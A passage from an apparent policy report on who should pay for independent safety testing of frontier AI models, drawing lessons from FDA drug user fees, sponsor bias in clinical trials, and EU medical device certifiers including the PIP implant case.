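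An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the testers, so developers would not be the testers' clients. It would set rules on who qualifies, rotate testers who had worked with one company for too long, and give all testers a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund by bringing together the founding members and providing the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

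Four days later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) called for "sustainable funding models for assessment services" but didn't offer to provide one. Anthropic's preference for pooled funding, which Stanciuc reported, has not led to a shared fund either.

Free riding probably explains part of the delay. A company that owes the fund $50 million keeps that money if it stays out. It can still use whatever test methods the fund publishes, and it benefits if the fund's work makes people trust AI more. Its own models go without the fund's tests, but it may not mind that. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in other voluntary schemes. For example, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. They would require AI companies by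 law to pay into a fund in advance, with a reserve for retesting and incidents.

The companies the fund oversees could also come to control it, a risk known as capture. If five companies contribute equally, any one of them can cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. The Forum's members develop the models the fund would test, so the Forum's role as convener would give them a say in the rules when those rules are easiest to shape. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies and testers offer technical advice but keep both out of the fund's governance, and would have a public body approve its budget and fees.

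Basing contributions on capital spending is also a problem, because a developer that rents its computing may have little of it. Much of the bill would then go to the cloud company that owns the data centres. Basing contributions on total computing costs would fix this. At a rate of 0.05%, Anthropic would owe about $20 million a year, since it spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure.

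*We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws*, an article in Fast Company Middle East, suggests a tax on revenue from AI products, with a higher rate for larger firms, to help pay for government-sponsored red teaming. Its three academic authors were writing in the early days of paid red teaming, when OpenAI had just advertised for a network of outside testers. They want results published once a product is out, so that start-ups can learn from tests that bigger companies paid for, but they accept that there is a case for secrecy before release.

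They don't suggest any rates, but suppose a company paid no tax on its first $100 million of AI revenue, 0.1% on the next $900 million and 0.2% on the rest. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, and a company with $20 billion would owe $38.9 million.

A tax prevents free riding much better than a voluntary fund, because companies can't decline to join. But it misses developers with little revenue. A company that lets anyone download its model for free may earn almost nothing from it, however dangerous the model is. The tax also moves the risk of capture to the legislature. Faivre and Cen warn that lobbying could weaken an AI tax while lawmakers are designing it, and that the money may go to something else unless the law earmarks it. But they note that the US Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority, whereas most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome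 a filibuster.

### Insurers, buyers and donors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with the insurer doing or commissioning the safety assessment. The insurer would have a reason to assess the risk accurately because it would lose money if it misjudged it. Car insurers already fund crash tests for a similar reason.

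An insurer wants a test to give it a good forecast of the claims it will have to pay, so it has little interest in damage beyond those claims. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage, the expected loss is $50 million for society but only $1 million for the insurer. The insurer would therefore refuse to spend $2 million on a test that could prevent the catastrophe.

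Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, and would keep public oversight for those. He also argues that the same precautions, such as better containment during testing, reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. That is plausible for containment, but less so for a specialised test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, because such a test might prevent very few ordinary claims.

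Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a narrower mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. It would encourage the few leading developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. This would work much like a compulsory pooled fund, since all the developers would pay for safety research that none would fund alone. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form without a law. He also cites critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

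Buyers care most about harm to themselves. A bank that wants to use a model for customer service has good reason to test whether it leaks account details, and almost none to test whether it can help a terrorist. Buyers can still improve safety within those limits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. The Decoder suggests that large customers and insurers could push developers toward outside oversight by demanding audits. However, each buyer would prefer that another buyer paid for testing, and has little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect strangers.

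Donors don't need the developer's permission to pay for tests that protect strangers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classes a philanthropic grant as money under the tester's own control for as long as it lasts, but gives only partial credit for computing power that a provider can withdraw. However, donors choose which dangers to test for, and a foundation worried about human extinction may not pay for tests of everyday fraud or discrimination.

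Some people also distrust the donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators have close ties to the AI industry and belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar attacks on testers. Shared funding doesn't make a finding wrong, and readers can check a well-documented jailbreak regardless of who funded the test. The funding matters more when testers report no findings, because readers have no way to check that result.

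### Where the cost ends up

Suppose a law charges developers $2 a year per subscriber to pay for testing, so a developer with 2 million subscribers owes $4 million. The developer raises its annual price by $1.20, which brings in $2.4 million if nobody cancels, and saves $600,000 by giving staff smaller pay rises. Profit falls by the remaining $1 million, so the owners bear only a quarter of the cost even though the developer paid the whole bill.

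A flat fee of $4 million per model would probably fall more heavily on the developer's owners. If the developer was already charging the most profitable price, the fee wouldn't change that price, and charging more would just drive customers away. But a smaller rival might not earn back the $4 million, and if it left the market, the remaining developers could raise their prices.

Kalkar and colleagues want companies rather than users to bear the cost, but they also want fees on a sliding scale. A fee that rises with revenue is easier on small companies, but it gives every company more reason to raise its prices, which would pass some of the cost to users. Faivre and Cen think some price increases are useful, because they reduce demand for a product that puts others at risk. The sums are also small for the biggest developers. The high estimate for one test comes to about four cents each when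 spread over 100 million paying users.

### Criteria for judging a scheme

Anyone comparing these schemes can ask the same questions of each.

| Criterion | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Enough testing | Does the money grow with the number of new models and their abilities, and does it cover retesting? | A fixed yearly budget while releases multiply |
| Honest results | Can a tester lose income or access by reporting bad news? | The developer alone decides whether to rehire |
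| Speed | Is the money available before the model is ready? | Every test needs a new grant or contract |
| Fairness | Once prices and wages have adjusted, do the people who gain from the model pay for its tests? | Taxpayers cover tests for a company that could easily afford them |
| Openness to new firms | How much of a new company's revenue would the bill take? | A start-up and a giant owe the same fee |

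Honest results should come first, because a false pass may lead people to take fewer precautions than if nobody had tested the model. The other four considerations involve trade-offs. For example, a public agency with a long queue may be fair but slow, while a developer that hires its usual contractor can start almost immediately.

The large developers' own proposals are most specific about keeping the market open to smaller companies. OpenAI says in its 2026 blueprint that federal rules shouldn't create unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Anthropic's proposal from June 2026 would require testing only from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, according to Quartz (2026). The high estimate for the cost of a test is less than 1% of a year's revenue for a company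 with $500 million in revenue, but 43% for one with $10 million.

An exemption like Anthropic's spares small companies the cost of testing, but it also exempts their models from the testing requirement, even if one turns out to be dangerous. A pooled fund or a tax could pay for testing small companies' riskiest models without charging those companies.

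## Drug trials: the maker pays for the trial and the review

In the United States, a small company can ask to pay no fee when it submits its first drug for approval. Fees from larger companies cover the work, and the drug gets the same review as any other. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, so researchers have had time to study how industry money affects the speed and honesty of testing.

### Two separate bills

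A drug maker pays for the trials of its drug and is known as their sponsor. It usually begins with a small group of people to find a safe dose (phase 1), then looks for signs that the drug works in patients (phase 2), and finally compares it with a placebo or another treatment in a larger group (phase 3). The trials it relies on to win approval are called pivotal trials. Sponsors often hire a contract research firm to recruit hospitals, monitor the work and manage the data. The sponsor picks that firm, agrees the price and decides whether to hire it again, as an AI developer does with a red-teaming company.

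The company pays for the trial and also pays a fee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company may sell the drug. The fee helps pay the people who check the trial evidence, whom the company does not choose. The FDA rarely tests a drug itself, but the company must send it a trial plan before giving an unapproved drug to people. FDA staff can later rerun the analysis on individual patients' data and inspect the hospitals involved.

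Drug makers pay FDA fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753, and one that doesn't costs half as much. The company then pays $416,857 a year for each approved product. The application and annual fees are both slightly lower than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, and device makers pay far less, at $636,732 for a full application.

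These fees paid for 77% of the FDA's spending on drug review in fiscal year 2025, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The share was 7% in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress lets the FDA spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, which was $288 million in 2025. But that minimum is the 1997 amount adjusted for inflation and doesn't rise with the workload, so fees have paid for most of the growth in spending.

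The way the FDA collects fees gives its reviewers some protection from financial pressure to approve drugs. About 80% of the planned revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already on the market. The application fee is due at submission, and the agency keeps it even if it rejects the drug. A rejection also means losing the product's future annual fee, but that is only about 0.03% of the yearly total. A private tester that displeases its largest client has much more to lose. The application fee also covers another review if the company resubmits a rejected drug.

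In 2025, applicants paid the fee on the equivalent of 68 full applications and paid no fee on about 51, or 43% of the total. Most of the exempt applications were for rare diseases, and about ten were from small businesses submitting their first drug. The industry's other payments helped to cover the reviews of the exempt applications.

### The payers help write the terms

PDUFA expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it has done every five years. The FDA and the industry have negotiated the next version, which would run until 2032. The FDA took public comments until October 2026 and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports an FDA official as saying that the midterm elections are unlikely to interfere with renewal.

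The negotiations show how much influence the payers have. An early idea was to penalize companies $10 million if they first tested a drug on people outside the United States. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) describes how the industry turned this into a discount of about $2 million for companies that run those first trials in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the discount would be half the application fee, and that the small-business waiver would be limited to US-based companies. Both changes need new legislation.

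In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet performance goals, such as finishing a review by a certain date. It negotiates those goals with the industry, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. The FDA also hears from patient and consumer groups, but they have less influence. When it met with them in April, some participants complained that the agreement included no measures of whether the fees were producing safer drugs (FDA, 2026). Others objected that independent researchers could not attend technical meetings between the agency and companies about monitoring drugs already on sale.

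Drug companies cannot choose their reviewer, but they help set its targets. They also have leverage every five years, when the fee law comes up for renewal, because the agency would lose most of its review budget if the law lapsed. At the end of fiscal year 2025, its reserves would have lasted about 11 and a half weeks. An AI fee would be less vulnerable to this kind of pressure if it had no expiry date and a public body set the performance goals without bargaining with the developers.

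### What a trial and a day of waiting cost

*Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore, 2018) put the median cost of a pivotal trial at $19 million, based on 138 trials for 59 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. Half of the trials cost between $12.2 million and $33.1 million, and the most expensive cost $346.8 million, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Estimated costs of clinical trials for FDA approval of novel therapeutics* (2018). Trials with better comparisons cost more. Those that tested the drug against another active drug averaged $48.9 million, compared with $13.5 million for those with no comparison group, according to AJMC's *More than 100-fold cost differences found for pivotal trials*.

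Other estimates are higher. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found published medians of up to $200 million per trial. A company also needs more than one trial, and most drug candidates fail. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimated a median direct cost of $150 million per drug approved in 2019, or $708 million including the cost of capital and of abandoned drugs. A bad result is less serious for an AI developer than for a drug company, because the developer can usually add a safeguard and test again.

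The costs of drug trials and AI tests differ less per day than in total. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, divided the budgets of 447 trials by their length. The table compares their daily figures with the low and high AI test budgets calculated earlier, spread over the 7 or 13 weeks after testers receive the model.

| | Drug | Frontier model |
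|---|---|---|
| One test | $19 million (median pivotal trial) | $364,000 to $4.3 million |
| Cost per day | $7,829 (phase 1) to $55,716 (phase 3) | About $7,400 to $47,000 |
| Length | About 95 months for all clinical trials | 7 to 13 weeks |

ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, quotes the figure of 95 months as an average. An AI test costs about as much per day as a drug trial, so it is cheaper mainly because it is much shorter. If a law required a year of testing at the high daily rate, the testing would cost about $17 million, close to the cost of a median pivotal trial.

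Delay costs drug makers much more than testing does. Smith and colleagues estimate that a drug loses about $800,000 in sales for each day of delay, while direct trial costs are about $40,000 a day. They calculated the lost sales by averaging the sales of 645 drugs over the time each had been on the market. The same team also published an estimate of about $500,000 from the same number of drugs, so the result is sensitive to how they average. Both estimates are for sales rather than profit, and both are far below the $4 million to $5 million a day that the industry had quoted since the 1990s.

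At $800,000 a day, a 13-week delay would cost the maker of a typical drug about $73 million in sales. A developer whose new model would bring in an extra $1 million a day would lose $91 million over the same period, more than 20 times the high estimate for the test. The true loss would depend heavily on what its rivals did in the meantime. Lost sales also help explain why drug companies tolerate the fee, which equals about six days of sales and so pays for itself if it makes the review even a week or two faster.

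### How sponsors affect the results

Drug trials offer unusually good evidence on what happens when a company pays for the test of its own product. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who funded them. Industry-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The standard checks for bias would not have revealed this difference, because industry-funded studies did about as well on them as the others, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

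This comparison can't prove that the money changed the results, because companies might pay for trials of more promising drugs. Tamar Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by studying psychiatric drugs that several trials had compared with one another. Suppose the maker of drug A pays for one trial of A against B, and somebody else pays for another. If funding has no influence, A's advantage over B should be about the same in both. Oostrom found that a drug looked about 50% more effective when its own maker had paid for the trial.

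Differences in the trials' design and patients explained little of this gap. Much of it seems to come from companies leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Turner and colleagues (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, 2008) found this pattern when they compared journal articles with the FDA's files on 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

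Preregistration makes this harder because the sponsor publicly records a trial and its main outcome before it starts, so outsiders can see if the trial goes unreported or the outcome changes. Medical journals began to insist on it in 2005, and Congress expanded the legal requirements in 2007. In Oostrom's data, the sponsor's advantage shrank as these rules took hold. The 50% figure may not apply to other drugs, however, because psychiatric trials measure success with rating scales, which may leave more room for influence than counting deaths does.

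Publicly funded trials need preregistration too, because academics who want an interesting result have some of the same temptations as a company that wants a profitable one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart trials funded by the US government. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, which may explain some of the drop.

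An AI developer has even more room to be selective, because it writes the system card and can leave out tests it doesn't like. It could be required to record each outside test in a public register before the tester gets access, including the tester's name, the hours, the dangers under study and the result that would count as a failure. Nobody could list the attacks in advance, since good attackers change their plans as they learn, but readers would at least know that a test had taken place and how much effort went into it. Registration would still leave the tester dependent on the developer for its next contract. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat removed the same kind of dependence for pollution auditors by paying them from a central pool.

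### Faster reviews and the trouble with deadlines

The fees were meant to speed up drug review, and review did get much faster. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviews took an average of more than 29 months in 1992 and now take a median of 12 months, or 8 months for priority drugs. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the law, and comparing an average with a median exaggerates the drop if a few reviews took very long. Other reforms over 30 years may also have helped, but the FDA used the fees to hire reviewers, and thousands of extra staff probably made some difference.

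*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its estimate of the harm, about 56,000 years of life lost, was well below the gains even though its assumptions were deliberately harsh. It blamed the fees for every drug from the period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and counted no benefit to anyone who took those drugs. But the calculation leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

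The deadlines that came with the fees are more controversial. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals clustered in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in that window had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times. Because withdrawals are rare, this estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

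FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and that they found no significant link after correcting them. The researchers corrected the errors but stood by their conclusion. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a longer analysis by Carpenter and a different group of colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The original odds ratio is too shaky to use in a policy argument. The bunching of approvals just before deadlines is better established, and it is a warning sign in itself because there is no medical reason for so many drugs to become ready then.

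An AI testing agency with a strict deadline could perform worse than the FDA. If the FDA misses a goal date, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the US framework described earlier, a missed deadline would let the developer release its model. A proposed change to PDUFA offers a better approach. If inspectors find problems at a factory, the FDA could extend its deadline once by three months while the company responds. An AI law could likewise give testers a single extension when they find a serious flaw late in the test.

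Faster review is also different from lighter testing, although the two can happen together. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that 80.6% of approvals rested on at least two pivotal trials in 1995–1997, compared with 52.8% in 2015–2017. Anyone who tracked only review times would miss this drop. The drop doesn't show that fees lowered the standard, since the FDA also changed its approach to rare diseases and cancer over this period.

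### Trials that the public pays for

Some useful trials would not happen if companies had to pay for them. By the 1990s, drug makers were selling several newer and more expensive medicines for high blood pressure, and they had little reason to test them against a cheap old diuretic. The US government ran that comparison in a trial called ALLHAT, which enrolled more than 42,000 people and cost over $100 million. The results, published in 2002, showed that the newer drugs were no better than the diuretic at preventing heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, and worse at preventing heart failure. The researchers had stopped testing one of the newer drugs early, partly because patients taking it had more heart failure.

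Pfizer, which made two of the drugs in ALLHAT, gave the trial some financial support, and several companies donated medicines. But the government's heart institute ran the trial, so no company could drop it when the results looked bad.

The government also pays for cancer trials through networks of hospitals. *Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies* traces the networks' costs back to 1980. Some researchers want public bodies to do much more. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposed in 2004 that a new public institute should run trials of prescription drugs. Every drug company would give the institute a share of its revenue, not tied to any particular drug. In *The Case for Public Funding and Public Oversight of Clinical Trials*, Lewis, Reichman and So (2007) also wanted an independent agency, instead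 of the companies, to choose the researchers. Italy adopted a limited version in 2005, when it began charging companies 5% of what they spend promoting drugs to doctors and using the money for independent research.

A public institute that had to test every new drug would face an enormous bill, including for drugs that fail. It would also have to decide which drugs to test first, and companies would lobby for theirs. Italy's narrower approach avoids most of these problems by paying for research that companies neglect. For AI, the equivalent would be a fund that tests several developers' models with the same attacks and publishes the comparison, which no developer wants to pay for because it might show that a rival is safer. However, ALLHAT took about eight years and studied drugs that patients were already taking, so it is a better model for testing after release than before it.

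### The idea of an FDA for AI

Proposals to regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs are older than today's chatbots. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, drew on the FDA's methods and recommended checkpoints at which developers of large AI models would have to prove the models were safe. Critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that approval rules would delay useful products and protect big companies from new competitors.

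Daniel Carpenter led the deadline studies. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) think that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody knows the full range of possible harms, and many companies may be involved in building and using one system. They do not rule out approval rules in the future, but think regulators would first need better tests.

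Much of this debate is about whether a government should be able to block a release. A government could copy the FDA's fee system without requiring a licence for release, by making developers pay into a pooled fund. But three differences between drugs and AI models would change how those fees should work.

A drug's formula stays the same after approval. If the maker wants to change the drug or sell it for a new use, it generally has to go back to the FDA, and since 2017 it hasn't paid an application fee for this. An AI developer may update its model every few weeks, or give it new tools that make old weaknesses more dangerous, and testing each new version costs almost as much as testing the first. The money from a large one-off application fee would therefore run out quickly, and if reviews of updates were free, the testers would go unpaid for most of their work. An annual fee that rises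 with the number of major updates would suit AI better.

Drug trials also have agreed endpoints. A sponsor and the FDA can agree in advance that a heart drug must reduce deaths by a certain amount. Statisticians can then work out how many patients the trial needs, so the sponsor knows roughly what it will cost. Red teams have no such stopping point, and more money nearly always buys more attacks. An AI regulator would have to set a minimum number of expert hours for each danger and acknowledge that this is partly a judgement about what is affordable.

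Testing also delays release. A drug maker usually has a patent, so rivals can't sell the same drug during its trials, and US law can restore up to five years of the patent time lost to testing and review. An AI developer has no such protection and can lose a lead of a few months during a 13-week test. Testing that seems cheap beside a drug trial may still be hard for a developer to accept if its competitors don't have to do the same.

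AI developers would be hard to persuade to pay a voluntary fee for review if they can release their models without one, because paying would not let them release any sooner. In 1992, paying for more reviewers was a good deal for drug companies because they could not sell a new drug without approval and were waiting more than two years to get it.

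## Medical devices: the maker hires the certifier

European device makers, like drug companies, can't sell a risky product until it is approved. But a device maker chooses and pays the certifier that decides. National governments authorise these certifiers, called notified bodies, which are usually private companies. A law that required AI developers to have their models tested but let them hire the tester would work in much the same way.

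### From application to certificate

A company that has designed a new knee implant can apply to any EU certifier, called a notified body, whose authorisation covers implants. If the certifier takes the job, the two sign a contract. Auditors visit the factory to check the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, purchasing and production. Other reviewers read the technical file, which includes the clinical evidence. If they are satisfied, the certifier issues its certificates, and the company can put the CE mark on the implant and sell it throughout the EU. The certifier then audits the company regularly. Most of the certifier's work is checking documents and procedures rather than the implants themselves. Makers of the simplest devices don't need a certifier and declare compliance themselves.

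Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, but the lists aren't binding, according to Chambers' *Commission publishes updated list of notified bodies' standard fees*. *Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* (2026), from the British certifier BSI, lists €6,048 for an application, €4,032 a day for reading the technical file, which normally takes 4 to 12 days, and €2,290 a day for an audit. If BSI spent eight days on the knee's file, one more on its clinical evaluation and five on the audit, the bill would be about €59,000, including the charges for issuing two certificates. After that, the company would pay at least €2,520 a year, plus the cost of further audits. Some certifiers are cheaper. The application fee is €2,480 in TÜV Rheinland's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities under the MDR* (2025) and €1,080 in the Czech Metrology Institute's *List of Standard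 Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities under the MDR*.

Even BSI's bill is far below $364,000, the low estimate for testing a frontier model, mainly because the certifier reads evidence the maker has already paid to produce, whereas a red team has to produce its own.

The wait may matter more to the company than the fee. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) collected data from all 53 notified bodies up to February 2026. Of those that had certified a quality system under the current rules, 62% typically took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract. When the product also needed its own certificate, 51% took 13 to 18 months and 31% took 19 to 24 months. These are percentages of notified bodies rather than devices, so a body with thousands of clients counts the same as one with ten.

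### Why a strict certifier can lose business

A CE mark gives access to the same market whichever notified body approved the device, so the maker has little reason to pay for a strict certifier and good reason to look for a quick one. Suppose a strict certifier spends 12 days on the file and takes 18 months overall, while a lenient one spends 4 days and takes 12 months. At BSI's daily rate, the strict review costs about €32,000 more. But if the device would bring in €10,000 a day, the extra six months would also cost the maker about €1.8 million in sales. A certifier can speed up its reviews by hiring more staff or by asking fewer questions, and the maker may be satisfied with either.

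EU law limits shopping around for a certifier. A maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and it has to disclose any earlier refusal. But it can still apply first to the one with the most lenient reputation.

In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how accommodating certifiers could be. They invented a metal hip implant modelled on one that had been recalled worldwide over safety. They presented it to 14 certifiers, known as notified bodies, in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that the journalists posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer, and that the *Telegraph* accused some certifiers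 of advising them on how to pass off products made elsewhere as local. The search for a licence also took the *BMJ*'s Deborah Cohen to an office block in Seoul, where an organisation was offering to certify products for European patients (*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, 2012).

Mesh Medical Device News Desk quoted Cohen as saying that many of the certifiers advertised themselves as "cheap and fast". The investigators also concluded that most were reluctant to demand clinical data. The sting is good evidence of what certifiers thought their customers wanted. It has limits, since the 14 certifiers were not a random sample of the 78 then operating, and a friendly sales meeting doesn't prove that the technical review would have been lax.

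### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and later the design of its silicone breast implants. TÜV first approved the quality system in 1997. From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a different gel from the one in its approved file. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and 2010 and found no breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The French health authority discovered the fraud when it inspected the company in March 2010. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed.

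PIP deceived its certifier, but anyone who compared its gel orders with its production figures would have seen that something was wrong. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November.

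TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. The EU's Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. It held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the maker's business records. But if there are signs that a device may break the rules, the notified body must do whatever is necessary to meet its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017) note in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court said the certifier's role is to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients can sue.

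One weakness of this test is that a less careful certifier will see fewer signs. TÜV was still held liable in France because the signs were in records its auditors had already seen. In 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of another 6,205, who couldn't show that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability but overturned part of that judgment. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for certified implants sold since April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it.

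A companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), comes closest to describing the effect of a long commercial relationship. Auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had found significant, repeated departures from the approved quality system in areas such as sterilisation and complaints. They played these down in their reports, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. The ruling doesn't prove that they did this to keep the fees. German courts had also rejected patients' claims before the *Schmitt* ruling, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, so the outcome in France was far from certain.

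Damages can far exceed the fees. A French court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women received that much, TÜV would owe about €223 million. In principle, liability that large should make certifiers careful, but these awards came almost 13 years after the fraud emerged. PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection that exposed it.

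AI testers can also receive incomplete records, as METR did with the first transcripts OpenAI sent it. A contract could require the tester to check the number of transcripts against the developer's computing logs every time, even when nothing seems suspicious.

### Tighter rules and long queues

After PIP and other scandals, the EU replaced its 1990s device law with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. Certifiers had to be authorised again, and devices already on sale needed new certificates. The MDR also requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. BSI charges at least €4,810 a day for these visits.

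Many certifiers did not get authorisation under the new device and diagnostics rules, or took years to get it. There were 78 certifiers in 2012, but only 39 had authorisation under the new rules in April 2023, and 53 had it by early 2026. Product Compliance Institute's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2025) reports that the EU has postponed the deadlines for existing devices several times, and that they now fall in December 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the product. It attributes the delays to low capacity at the certifiers, makers that weren't ready, and strict rules that cover even old products.

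The size of the queue is hard to measure. By February 2026, makers had filed 31,902 applications under the MDR, and certifiers had issued about 18,000 certificates. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the number of devices waiting, because the applications include those that certifiers refused or makers withdrew, as well as 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate, and one application can lead to several certificates. The running total of applications, which should only rise, also fell by 763 in the last two months of 2025 because one certifier had begun to count differently.

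RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the number of certificates doubled in 2024 but rose by only 45% in 2025. These are running totals, so the percentage would shrink even if certifiers issued certificates at a constant rate. They issued roughly 5,600 in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025, a drop of about 7%. The figures come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), in which 41 of the 52 authorised certifiers took part.

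Makers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies told the Austrian researchers that more than half of the applications they received were complete. A 2025 survey found that files spent 58% of the process with the maker and 42% with the certifier, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. But certifiers supplied both sets of figures, and they have an interest in blaming their clients.

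Refusals are weak evidence of how strict certifiers are. Notified bodies had refused 989 MDR applications, or 3%, most often because the product was outside their authorisation or the paperwork was incomplete. They cited a lack of resources in only 30 cases, so the shortage seems to have caused long waits rather than rejections. A low refusal rate could mean that certifiers are lenient, or that makers fix problems when told about them.

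The new rules probably also led companies to drop products. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission, which found that more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges to cope. That figure counts companies rather than products, so a company that dropped one catheter counts the same as one that dropped fifty devices. It also doesn't measure how many patients lost a product they needed, or how many of the dropped products were better off the market.

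Long queues may have given certifiers less reason to please makers, because a maker that would have to wait 18 months elsewhere can't easily threaten to take its business away. But a shortage of certifiers is an expensive way to make them more independent, especially for small companies, which make up about 90% of Europe's 38,000 medical technology firms, by the European Commission's count.

### The Commission's plan to loosen the rules

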